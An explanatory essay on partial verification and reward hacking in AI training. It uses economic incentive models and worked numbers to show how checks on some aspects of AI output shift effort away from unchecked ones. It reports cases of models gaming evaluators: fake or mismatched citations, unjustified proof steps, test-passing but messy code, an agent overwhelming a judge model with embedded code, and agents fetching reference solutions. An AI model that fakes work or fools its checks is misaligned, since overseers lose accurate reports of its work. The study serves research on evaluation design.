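# Partial verification of AI output and the gaming of what is not checked

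## What is partial verification, and what counts as gaming?

Partial verification means checking some aspects of a piece of work and then approving or rewarding the whole. A good computer program, for instance, gives the right output, runs quickly, resists attack and is easy for the next programmer to change, but a test that compares outputs checks only the first of these. Schools, tax offices and factories have long inspected what they could and trusted the rest. The practice now matters in artificial intelligence because AI systems write code, research reports and mathematics faster than people can read them, and because developers use the same partial checks to train those systems. The unchecked aspects might improve, stay the same or get worse. Adding another check might make faking less worthwhile overall, or it might only move the faking elsewhere.

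Code gives the clearest example. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), coding agents (language models that can run commands and edit files) had to write a tool for searching source code and then extend it four times, each time building on their own earlier work. In one solution, most of the tool's decisions were in a single 117-line function, where one loop held a chain of branches for every kind of rule and source of matches. The tests run the program and compare its output with the expected output, so this program could pass as easily as a tidy one, though a programmer adding support for another language would quickly notice the difference.

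The trouble is harder to see with citations. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reproduces a model's answer to a question about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. The answer gives an efficacy of about 91% against symptomatic Covid-19 and cites a paper by its index number. The number leads to a real article, but it is an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure is roughly right and the answer names the right trial, but the link is wrong. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) orders three checks by difficulty: whether the link opens, whether the page is on the topic, and whether it supports the claim. The eye study passes only the first.

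In mathematics, a model can give the right answer without any argument for it. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a model's solution to a problem that asks for every pair of functions f and g satisfying a certain equation. The correct answer is f(n) = n and g(n) = 1. The model tried two other pairs, found that each led to a contradiction, and then wrote down the correct pair without deriving it. It tested that pair for n = 1 and declared it the only solution for all n. A grader who checks only the final answer against an answer key would give this solution full marks, and would do the same for a pupil who simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s.

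### How a model learns from a reward

A language model generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece from a set of probabilities. Training changes the numbers inside the model that determine those probabilities, and reinforcement learning bases the changes on a score called the reward. In the simplest version, which *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model produces several candidate answers to a question, and a verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make the answers that scored 1 more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats with another question.

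The verifier is whatever checks the output. It can be a test suite, an answer key, a proof checker, a person or another model. When an automatic check supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists typical checks such as unit tests for programs, exact matching for mathematical answers, and comparison with retrieved documents for citations.

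Many tasks have no answer key, so developers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that a judge (usually a model) applies to each answer. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write the reward as a weighted sum: r = Σ wₖsₖ, where sₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ its weight. Jeong uses a rubric for grading rather than training, and one of its questions asks whether therapies aimed at the brain's waste-clearing system could prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. A good answer must mention a particular protein mechanism, state that no such therapy has entered an Alzheimer's trial, and avoid calling any such therapy proven. If those criteria carried weights of 1, 2 and 3, an answer that met only the first two would score 3 out of 6. The sum does not depend on whether the answer is well organised or whether its other claims are true.

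Training against a verifier can raise the average reward while making correct answers less frequent. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) uses the term "accepted errors" for answers that satisfy the verifier but fail the task. The probability of acceptance is p = p_G + p_H, where p_G is the probability of a correct answer and p_H that of an accepted error. Training pushes p up regardless of how it divides between the two. Suppose a verifier accepts 50 answers in 100, of which 40 are correct, and after training accepts 70, of which 35 are correct. The average reward has risen from 0.5 to 0.7, while the frequency of correct answers has fallen from 0.4 to 0.35. This happens whenever the correct share of accepted answers falls by a larger factor than the acceptance rate rises.

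### Earning approval and faking it

A system earns approval on an aspect of its output when it does the work that aspect calls for, and fakes approval when it only makes the output look as if the work was done. With citations, for example, a system earns approval by reading a paper and citing it for what it reports, and fakes approval by attaching a real paper from roughly the right field that it hasn't read.

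The wider term is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training in ways its designers did not want. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, traces it to the use of stand-ins, such as user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and passing unit tests for working code. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that the agent often optimises the objective exactly as its designers specified it, and that the fault is in the specification.

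Definitions differ on whether gaming requires intent. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) sort agents' benchmark passes into legitimate passes, unearned passes and violations. An unearned pass does not reflect the ability the task was meant to measure. They count it as a violation only if there is evidence of a concrete bypass or misrepresentation, evidence that the agent knowingly chose it (unless the act is deceptive in itself), and a link to the grade. Moya and colleagues, by contrast, count any accepted error as a hack. The strict definition suits an inquiry into what a particular agent did. The loose one is more useful for studying how a check affects training, because a reward strengthens a lucky error just as it strengthens a deliberate trick. The vaccine citation would be an unearned pass under a check of whether links open,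 though nothing in it points to a deliberate choice.

The route a system takes depends partly on how much computation and how many search steps it requires. During training, it also depends on how many attempts the system needs before the route first brings a reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that training pushes models into an evaluator's blind spots because high scores are easier to get there, and that models come to exploit the dimensions on which satisfying the evaluator is easier than doing the task.

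Let e(c) be the effort a system of capability c needs to earn approval on some aspect of its output by doing the real work, and f(c) the effort it needs to get that approval by faking the work. The faking threshold is the level of capability above which f(c) is less than e(c). Faking also takes skill, and a weak model may be no better at writing a convincing false proof than a true one. For some aspects the threshold is very low, since copying the identifier of a real paper takes almost no ability. For others there may be no threshold, if only the real work satisfies the verifier. The threshold therefore depends on the aspect and on how it is checked, so a model can be above it for citations and still below it for proofs.

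### A fooled check and an incomplete check

In the three opening examples, the checks were accurate about what they covered but incomplete. The tests could run correctly, the link opened and the final answer matched the key. A more careful answer key would have changed nothing, because the fault lay in what the checks left out.

A check is fooled when it gives the wrong result on the very thing it is meant to check. During training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, one agent began embedding increasingly complex strings of code in the text it submitted. This overwhelmed the model that served as judge, which then passed work that should have failed. A less dramatic case could occur with a rubric, if a criterion asks for two things and the judge marks it as met when the answer supplies only one.

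Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built their study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, around this difference and measured each part. They give the same answers and rubric to the training judge and to a panel of three stronger judges. If the training judge credits a criterion that the panel rejects, the training judge is wrong. They then compare strong judges who use the rubric with strong judges who assess the answer as a whole. If the judges using the rubric prefer an answer that the other judges rate worse overall, the rubric has left something out.

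A check that was fooled needs a better judge or a barrier against the trick, while an incomplete check needs another criterion or some other way of finding out about the missing aspect. Which problem a check has can depend on how the aspect is defined, so anyone who uses the distinction has to name the aspect first. For example, a program might pass every available test but fail on inputs the tests omit. If the aspect is "correct on all inputs", the tests accepted an incorrect program, so the check on that aspect failed. If the aspect is "correct on the tested inputs", the check worked, and the program's behavior on other inputs is unchecked.

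It is also a different question from whether the agent actively did anything to get the pass. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) distinguishes between passes that arise passively from thin test coverage and passes that an agent obtains by, for example, fetching the reference solution from the internet.

### Difficulty, neglect and displacement

Suppose a model's code passes its tests but is hard to read. The cause could be difficulty, meaning the model could not have written readable code whatever anyone checked. It could be neglect, meaning the model could have learned to write readable code, but training rewarded only passing the tests, so test results improved and readability did not. Or it could be displacement, meaning that introducing the tests made readability worse or led the model to fake it more. The check itself is to blame only in displacement. Dropping the tests in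 a case of neglect would lose their benefit without making the code more readable.

Telling them apart requires running the same system with and without the check and measuring the unchecked aspect both times. A third run that also rewards the unchecked aspect helps show whether the system does poorly on it because of neglect or because it is difficult. The table gives invented readability scores out of 100.

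| Explanation | Trained without the tests | Trained with the tests | Trained with the tests and a reward for readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 40 | 40 | 41 |
| Neglect | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Displacement | 55 | 40 | could be either |

The middle column is 40 in every row, and it is often the only column anyone has. Comparing the model before and after training is a poor substitute for the missing control. If readability was 30 before training, a rise to 40 looks like progress, but in the displacement row the model would have reached 55 without the tests. The control has to go through the same training, with only the check changed.

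Readability must be measured with a held-out check, one whose result never rewards or guides the system. Orlanski and colleagues score the structure of the code without letting the agents see the result. Developers can unintentionally stop a check from being held out if they use its score to choose between versions of a model, because the score then shapes the model.

Moya and colleagues prove that training records cannot replace such a check. The verifier could give the same scores whether every accepted answer was correct or some were wrong. Training would then run the same way in both cases and leave records that no monitor could tell apart. More detailed logs would not help, because they would still not show whether the accepted answers were correct.

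*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) comes close to the ideal design. It starts with a verifier that computes the true reward exactly, then breaks one stage at a time to make seven faulty versions. The exact verifier also scores every output, so the error in each reward is known, and training on the exact reward provides the control. Readability and honest citation have no exact verifier, so a held-out check on them will sometimes be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat their panel of judges as a stronger reference, not as the truth.

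### Why a gap between two scores is not enough

Subtracting the unchecked score from the checked one cannot replace the comparison, because some of that gap is not caused by gaming. A source cannot support a claim unless it exists, so the share of citations that support their claims can never exceed the share that exist, even if the system is honest. A system that games neither of two tests will also score lower on the harder one.

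Good human work may not always meet the stricter standard. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had the maintainers of software projects review AI-written code changes that had passed automated tests (*Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, 2026). The maintainers could reject a change for its quality, for instance because it was verbose or ignored the project's standards. Without being told which changes were which, they also reviewed human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they rejected some of those too. The agents also had only one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise after feedback. METR therefore does not conclude that the agents were incapable of better code, and a rejection under these conditions is not evidence that they faked anything.

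Other gaps come from how people measure. Tu and colleagues warn that score differences can reflect unequal numbers of attempts, unstable judges, or test questions that leaked into the training data. The choice of denominator also matters. If accepted errors go from 10 in 50 accepted answers to 12 in 80, their share falls from 20% to 15% even though their number rises. Luo and colleagues note a related problem with rates that cover only the tasks a model passed. When a model stops cheating on a task it cannot solve, it fails the task, and the task drops out of the calculation.

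Auditing individual attempts can show that a particular pass was unearned. Showing that the tests made such passes more common requires comparison with a run that lacked the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits by model-based judges, some of which examine groups of failed attempts on coding tasks and assess whether the cause was real difficulty, unclear requirements, a broken environment or faulty grading. Other judges check successful attempts for exploited gaps in the tests.

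## When does checking one aspect draw effort away from the others?

Economists have studied this problem in human workers. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage when they could measure part of the work and pay for that. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up on curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and to drill the basic skills on the test. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the outcome depends on whether working more on one task makes work on the other harder or easier.

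### Two tasks, one of them paid

Suppose a worker puts effort t₁ into one task and t₂ into another, at a joint cost C(t₁, t₂). The employer can measure only the first task and pays a₁ for each unit of it. The second task brings the worker a return of a₂ per unit, perhaps from pride in the work, which the employer cannot change. (Holmstrom and Milgrom put this motive into the cost function instead, which comes to the same thing.) The worker adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

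a₁ = C₁ and a₂ = C₂

Here C₁ is the marginal cost of the first task, meaning the cost of a little more t₁, and C₂ is that of the second. Now the employer raises a₁ slightly. Let C₁₁ be the rate at which C₁ rises with t₁, C₂₂ the rate at which C₂ rises with t₂, and C₁₂ the rate at which effort on either task raises the marginal cost of the other. Both conditions must hold again after the change, so

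C₁₁·dt₁ + C₁₂·dt₂ = da₁ and C₁₂·dt₁ + C₂₂·dt₂ = 0

Solving the pair for dt₂ gives

dt₂/da₁ = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁·C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume strictly convex costs (roughly, that in any mix of tasks each further unit of effort costs more than the last), so the denominator is positive. The sign of C₁₂ therefore determines whether a higher reward for the paid task raises or lowers effort on the unpaid one. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes, meaning that work on one makes work on the other costlier, and effort on the unpaid task falls. If C₁₂ is negative, they are complements and that effort rises.

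Let C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁t₂, so that C₁₂ = k, and let both returns start at 1. With k = 0.5, the worker puts 0.67 into each task. Raising a₁ to 1.5 increases t₁ to 1.33 and reduces t₂ to 0.33. With k = −0.5, the worker starts at 2 on each task, and the same raise increases t₁ to 2.67 and t₂ to 2.33. In the first case, effort on the second task halved even though total effort rose from 1.33 to 1.67, so a task can lose effort even when the worker has no fixed amount to divide.

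Two aspects of an AI's output can be substitutes in one setting and complements in another. A coding agent with few steps left may have to choose between fixing a failing test and tidying a function, but earlier in the job, tidying the function might be the quickest way to find the bug behind the failure. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) compares these links, where work on one aspect makes work on another harder or easier, to how the features of a model's output constrain one another.

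### When a weaker reward is better

The second of the two conditions above also shows that each extra unit of t₁ changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂. An employer who knows this should count it when setting the rate. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the employer of one more unit of each task. If the employer can measure the first task without error, the best rate is

a₁ = B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂

Holmstrom and Milgrom's full formula also divides this by a term that grows with the noise in the measure and the worker's dislike of risk. In the numerical case with k = 0.5, if both tasks are worth 1 per unit, the best rate is 0.5. If the unpaid task is worth 2, the best rate is zero, even though the paid task is measured perfectly. With k = −0.5 and both tasks worth 1, the best rate is 1.5, because each unit of paid work brings some unpaid work with it.

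They also study perfect substitutes, where cost depends only on the total t₁ + t₂. Then C₁₁, C₂₂ and C₁₂ are all equal, the denominator in the formula is zero, and all effort goes to whichever task pays more. Their example is a contract to renovate a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job with neither of these is worth nothing to the owner. They assume that the builder will willingly work up to a point for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how that time is split, so the owner can ask for a sensible mix. Even a small bonus for finishing on time would move all the effort to speed, so the best contract has no bonus.

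That result needs strong assumptions, and a developer who gave a model no reward for correct code could not train it by reinforcement. The milder conclusion, that the right weight on a check depends partly on what the check leaves out, applies more easily to AI training. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The employer can then reward the first person strongly without drawing effort away from the second person's tasks.

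### Measures that are out of line with value

An aspect can get too little effort even when a check covers it. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that pay on a measure other than the employer's real objective. Such contracts generally fail to give the best incentives, even when the worker is indifferent to risk, and their efficiency depends on how the measure relates to the objective. If a test suite has fifty tests for reading input files and one for handling passwords, a model rewarded for the share of tests it passes gains much more from work on the input files, whichever matters more to the user.

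Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, applied this reasoning to an AI whose objective omits some of what people care about. In their model, the world has several attributes, each with a minimum level, and people's utility rises with each attribute. A resource constraint limits the possible combinations. The AI maximises a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. If the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because lowering it always frees resources for an attribute in the proxy.

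They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100. The total score is highest, at 20, when each score is 5. Optimizing a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement quality leads to about 7.1 on each of those and 0 on the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, which starts with high diversity and well-being, total utility rises for a while and then falls below its starting level.

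Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. For any level of utility, however low, completely optimising the proxy leaves utility at or below that level if two conditions hold. First, for every utility level, the set of possible states with at least that utility is compact (closed and bounded), which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Second, the minimum value of at least one omitted attribute is low enough. The compactness condition holds, for example, if extra amounts of each attribute add less and less value relative to their cost, and neither the values nor the costs of different attributes interact.

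The floor condition applies differently to different aspects of software. The loss from messy code is limited because its owner can throw it away and start again, whereas a security hole can cost far more than the program was ever worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that more of any attribute always uses up resources, which excludes cases where tidy code makes tests easier to pass. Their theorem concerns the end of optimisation, so the partial objective can still do good for a long period beforehand, as it does in the simulation.

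One proposed remedy is to hold the attributes the proxy omits at their current levels, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. Another is to revise the proxy as the AI works, each time choosing the attributes that currently bring the most value for the resources they use. Utility goes up at each step if the AI wastes nothing and doesn't move too fast between revisions.

### Why unchecked aspects get too little

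Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt these ideas to trained language models. Their Proposition 1 uses four of the paper's five axioms: quality has at least two aspects, the evaluation doesn't cover all of them, the system responds to the evaluation, and the system's total effort is limited. The quality of each aspect rises with the effort put into it, but each further unit of effort adds less.

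Each aspect has a true weight w, which is how much the designer values it, and each checked aspect has a reward weight r. A number L between 0 and 1 measures how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, as opposed to whatever it has absorbed of the designer's own goals. The system then behaves as if it were dividing its effort according to these effective weights:

- checked aspect: L·r + (1 − L)·w
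- unchecked aspect: (1 − L)·w

By Proposition 1, unchecked aspects get less effort than they would in the ideal division, which uses the true weights. The proof uses the ratio of each aspect's effective weight to its true weight, which is 1 − L for an unchecked aspect and higher for a checked one because r is positive. Suppose an unchecked aspect got at least its ideal effort. Its next unit of effort would then bring no more than in the ideal division. In the division the system chooses, the next unit must be worth the same everywhere, judged by the effective weights, or the system would move effort around. Because checked aspects have a higher ratio, each would have to get more than its ideal effort, and no unchecked aspect could get less than its ideal. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

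Wang and Huang also define a distortion index, the effective weight divided by the true weight. They propose calculating it before deploying a model, by working out how strongly the reward model responds to each aspect and asking experts how much each one matters. For example, if the human ratings used to train a reward model favour pleasing answers over accurate ones, the index for user satisfaction will be high, which they take to predict flattery.

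They give a poor answer to the objection that a single judge scoring the whole output could cover every aspect. They reply that one score has only one dimension and so loses the most information. But in their own model the designer's objective is also one number, and a judge that reported it exactly would cause no distortion. Distortion depends on how much each aspect moves the score, which was Baker's concern.

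### What one more check does

Proposition 1 compares the result of partial checking with an ideal. It does not show that adding a check makes the remaining aspects worse, let alone the output as a whole. A small example with three aspects, A, B and C, shows how these claims differ. Quality is the square root of effort, the budget is 11 units, L = 0.5 and r = 2, so effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight.

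| True weights of A, B, C | What the evaluator checks | Effort on A, B, C | Total value | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | A | 9, 1, 1 | 5 | 5.74 |
| 1, 1, 1 | A and B | 5.21, 5.21, 0.58 | 5.33 | 5.74 |
| 1, 1, 3 | A | 5.21, 0.58, 5.21 | 9.89 | 11 |
| 1, 1, 3 | A and B | 3.67, 3.67, 3.67 | 9.57 | 11 |
| 1, 1, 3 | A and B, with r = 0.5 for B | 4.89, 1.22, 4.89 | 9.95 | 11 |
| 1, 1, 3 | A and C | 2.83, 0.31, 7.86 | 10.65 | 11 |

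When the three aspects matter equally, checking B as well as A takes effort from both A and C, and effort on C drops from 1 to 0.58. Total value still rises from 5 to 5.33, because A had been getting far too much effort. When C matters three times as much as the others, the same check reduces effort on C from 5.21 to 3.67, and total value falls from 9.89 to 9.57. The value lost relative to the ideal grows from 1.11 to 1.43, even though coverage rises from one aspect to two. A later step in Wang and Huang's argument, about agents with many tools, relies on the opposite pattern, in which distortion grows as coverage shrinks.

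The harm comes from the strength of the reward. If B earns a reward of 0.5 instead of 2, the total rises slightly, to 9.95, consistent with Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice about weak incentives. In this model a small enough reward for a new check always helps, because the effort it attracts comes partly from aspects that already have a check, where the next unit is worth less, and partly from other unchecked aspects, where it is worth the same. Checking C instead of B raises the total further, although B then falls to 0.31.

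The example also shows that an aspect with a higher distortion index doesn't always get more effort. Wang and Huang state that it does when all aspects respond to effort in the same way, but this holds only if the true weights are also equal. In the third row, A has an index of 1.5 and C an index of 0.5, yet both get 5.21 because C has a higher true weight. The index does correctly rank aspects by the value of the next unit of effort, which is greatest where the index is lowest. It is therefore a reasonable guide to where a new check would be useful, if anyone can estimate the weights.

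The model also implicitly assumes that the system divides its effort perfectly when nothing is checked, since the effective weights become proportional to the true ones as the rewards shrink towards zero. Total effort is also fixed. An evaluator who rewards only some aspects therefore always does worse than one who rewards nothing, and nobody would have a reason to check anything. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, by contrast, the worker works more when the pay rises. Real developers use rewards because the untrained system falls well short of what they want, and a model that assumes perfect behaviour at the start cannot show whether partial checks would improve such a system.

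### Does a trained model have a fixed budget?

Wang and Huang point out that all computation is finite, but a limit forces a trade-off only when the model reaches it. A model that is allowed 10,000 words but stops at 2,000 can meet a new criterion by writing more. Some aspects, such as giving variables sensible names, may take almost no effort per answer once the model has learned them. Wang and Huang reply that the model only needs to behave as if it were dividing a budget. They suggest testing this by varying the budget and the rewards, but leave the experiments to future work.

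Research on calibration provides some evidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Ordinary RLVR rewards correct answers and ignores stated confidence, so it leaves calibration unchecked, but researchers can measure calibration exactly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Rewarding only correctness raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on this task but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 across six others.

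The model seems to have become more confident in all its answers, and the extra correct answers on the trained task hid this. The improvement on that task therefore probably doesn't reflect better judgement. A model that gave every answer 100% confidence would have an error of exactly 0.37 at 63% accuracy, the level on the trained task, and 0.46 at 53.9%, the level on the other tasks. Both match the measured errors.

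Damani and colleagues then added a reward for calibration. The model states a confidence q and receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that result. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so choosing a worse answer in order to look well calibrated would lower the expected reward. Calibration error on the trained task fell to 0.03, while accuracy was 62.1%, nearly the same as before. On the other tasks, calibration error fell to 0.21 and accuracy rose slightly. If the network had a fixed budget of effort in any important sense, the calibration reward used very little of it.

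The form of the added reward matters a great deal, however. If the squared difference is replaced with log loss, another standard way of scoring forecasts, an answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of about −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence gets 0. Damani and colleagues warned of this problem with unbounded scores, and results in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) fit the warning. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a log-loss reward got about 0.01% of medium-difficulty questions right, against 63% for the version trained only on correctness. The log-loss model's calibration error was just 0.005, because it was almost always wrong and had almost no confidence. The added reward destroyed the model's accuracy, but not because effort was in short supply.

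Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, did find lower accuracy when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with Damani and colleagues' reward than when they rewarded correctness alone. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, accuracy was 32.8% compared with 40.0%. The average over five sets of mathematics problems differed much less, at 56.5% compared with 57.4%. The model trained with Damani and colleagues' reward did better on three of the five sets and worse only on the two AIME contests, which have just 30 problems each.

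They attribute the trade-off to a conflict between two directions of learning. One way to reduce an overconfident model's calibration error is to make its confident answers rarer. If confident answers are also more often correct, as they assume, this removes correct answers. To fix this, they had the model write its reasoning and answer first and its confidence afterwards, and applied the reward for correctness only to the first part and the reward for calibration only to the second. Accuracy was then 41.6% on the 2024 AIME and averaged 60.8% over the five sets, with much better calibration than under the reward for correctness alone. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to give the tasks to different people, except that the same network does both tasks. Since the network's size stayed the same throughout, the trade-off in the earlier version came largely from how the training assigned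 credit.

An unchecked aspect can also get worse even when it doesn't compete for effort with the checked one. Ma and colleagues prove that a reward for correctness alone is highest when the model puts all of its probability on correct answers, and that it can do this by always producing the same one. The reward does nothing to limit the probabilities on questions the model gets wrong. During their training run, the model's average confidence, calculated from those probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence also increased, even though being overconfident saved it no effort.

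### When aspects go together

The evaluator is supposed to set the weights in Wang and Huang's model, but training can change them. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) examines GRPO, a common training algorithm that compares a model's answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the average. When the score is a sum of several rewards, the reward that varies most between answers has the most influence. If the designer gives equal weight to two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the signal that drives learning are 0.20 and 0.98.

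Researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. After training, a Llama model's readability score had risen from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score had fallen from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model avoided difficult Japanese words by writing in English, and its readability score was 0.99. When the rewards were rescaled to have the same spread before being added, the trained model scored 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability. A held-out judge preferred the ordinary GRPO translations to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time, and preferred the rescaled version's 68.8% of the time.

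With another model, Sarashina, accuracy also fell under ordinary GRPO, from 0.66 to 0.62, but the judge preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's 66% of the time. As in the first pair of rows in the table, the output improved overall even though one aspect got worse.

The second term in Ichihara and colleagues' formula depends on how the rewards vary together. If the two rewards in the example had a correlation of 0.8, the weaker one's correlation with the learning signal would be 0.86 instead of 0.20. Training affects an aspect outside the reward only through this kind of correlation. If the attempts that pass the tests also tend to be tidier, reinforcing them will make tidy code more common even though no one checks for it, but if shortcuts pass more often than careful solutions, tidy code will become rarer. The relationship can also change as the model learns,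 for instance if it discovers a new trick for passing tests.

Wang and Huang accept that unchecked aspects can benefit from effort spent on related ones, but argue that unchecked aspects will still get too little effort unless the relationship is perfect. Too little effort need not mean lower quality, though. In the example with equal weights, if half of B's quality also counts towards C, as good comments might make code easier to maintain, checking B cuts the effort spent directly on C from 0.90 to 0.49, but C's quality rises from 1.66 to 1.93. Someone who measured only effort, for example by counting the steps an agent spends on maintenance, would wrongly infer displacement.

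Checking one aspect can also affect another through what a model learns about being judged. Wang and colleagues describe evidence that training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can teach a model a general strategy of treating the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this strategy carries over to other tasks. If so, a badly designed check on one aspect could encourage faking on another, even if the two don't draw on the same effort or other resources.

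## Does an added check raise the capability at which faking pays?

In the previous section's models, a system divides its effort between aspects. A system can also choose, for each aspect, whether to do the work or fake it. If faking gets easier as systems become more capable, an added check might help by raising the capability at which faking becomes worthwhile. The model below uses invented numbers to show when a check would do this.

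### Three thresholds in one report

Suppose a system of capability k writes a report that cites a source. An evaluator approves the report if three things look right: the source exists, it supports the claim, and the argument is sound. Earning costs stay fixed, while faking costs fall in proportion to capability. (Real systems also get better at honest work, so the model assumes that faking gets cheaper faster.)

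| Aspect | Cost of earning | Cost of faking | Faking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source exists | 1 | 2/k | 2 |
| The source supports the claim | 4 | 12/k | 3 |
| The argument is sound | 6 | 30/k | 5 |

Each threshold is the capability k at which faking costs as much as earning, so it equals the numerator of the faking cost divided by the cost of earning. Below k = 2 the system does everything honestly. Above 2 it invents sources, above 3 it also fakes the support, and above 5 it fakes the argument too.

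Adding a check that only a real source can pass raises the lowest threshold from 2 to 3. If the evaluator checks the argument instead, the lowest threshold stays at 2, because inventing a source is as easy as before. When the effort spent on each aspect doesn't depend on the others, as here, a check delays the first fake only if it covers the aspect with the lowest threshold, and then only until capability reaches the next-lowest threshold.

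The lowest threshold doesn't measure how much a system gains by faking. A system with k = 6 fakes all three aspects and spends 7.33 instead of 11, saving 3.67. Checking the source reduces the saving to 3, and checking the argument reduces it to 2.67. Checking the argument therefore does more against a strong system than checking the source, though it does nothing against one with k = 4.

### When a check reaches beyond its own aspect

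The assumption of separate costs fails even in this example. In the table, a system at k = 2.5 invents a source and then honestly makes sure that the source supports the claim, which is impossible. A system that invents the source must also fake the support, at a joint cost of 14/k, compared with 5 for doing both honestly. The lowest threshold without any check is therefore 2.8, and checking that the source exists raises it only to 3. Checking that the source supports the claim raises it to 5 and makes the easier existence check unnecessary, because nobody can pass the support check with a source that doesn't exist.

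A check on one aspect can also raise the threshold for another when the same work serves both. A system that has to read the source to pass the check on support may then find it easier to write a sound argument. If the effort of earning falls from 6 to 3, the threshold for the argument doubles from 5 to 10. But reading the source might also help the system write a convincing bad argument. If the effort of faking halves too, from 30/k to 15/k, the threshold returns to 5. The check raises the threshold for the second aspect only if it reduces the effort of honest work by a larger factor than the effort of faking.

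The third possibility is that a fake contradicts something the evaluator has verified. For instance, once an evaluator has confirmed a study's total number of patients, invented subgroup figures have to add up to that total. This makes faking harder, provided that someone notices when the figures don't add up. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) offers some support, since it found that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies. A capable system could avoid the inconsistencies, so this protection probably weakens as k rises.

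### When a passed check makes the rest easier to fake

An evaluator who knows that the source is real may read the rest less carefully, which might reduce the effort needed to fake support from 12/k to 10/k. The capability at which faking support becomes worthwhile would then fall from 3 to 2.5, below the threshold of 2.8 without any check. In this example, adding the existence check lowers the threshold if it reduces the effort needed to fake support by more than about 7%.

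This can happen even when the evaluator is careful. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied warnings on false news headlines and showed that a reader who updates beliefs correctly should trust headlines without a warning more than before. For example, if fact-checkers examine three in four of 80 headlines, half of them true, and make no mistakes, they put warnings on 30 of the 40 false ones. Of the 50 headlines without a warning, 40 are true, so a reader's confidence in each of them should rise from 50% to 80%. If the fact-checkers also mark the true headlines they examined, only 20 headlines are left unmarked. Half of those are true, so confidence in them should stay at 50%.

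In an experiment with 1,568 people willing to share political content online, participants would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines when no headlines had labels. When three-quarters of the false headlines carried a "FALSE" stamp, participants would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped ones and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones. Adding "TRUE" stamps to most of the true headlines brought willingness to share the unstamped false headlines slightly below the level with no labels. An earlier experiment with 5,271 people used a less noticeable warning and found a much smaller effect on belief. The average accuracy rating of unflagged false headlines rose from 0.220 to 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1.

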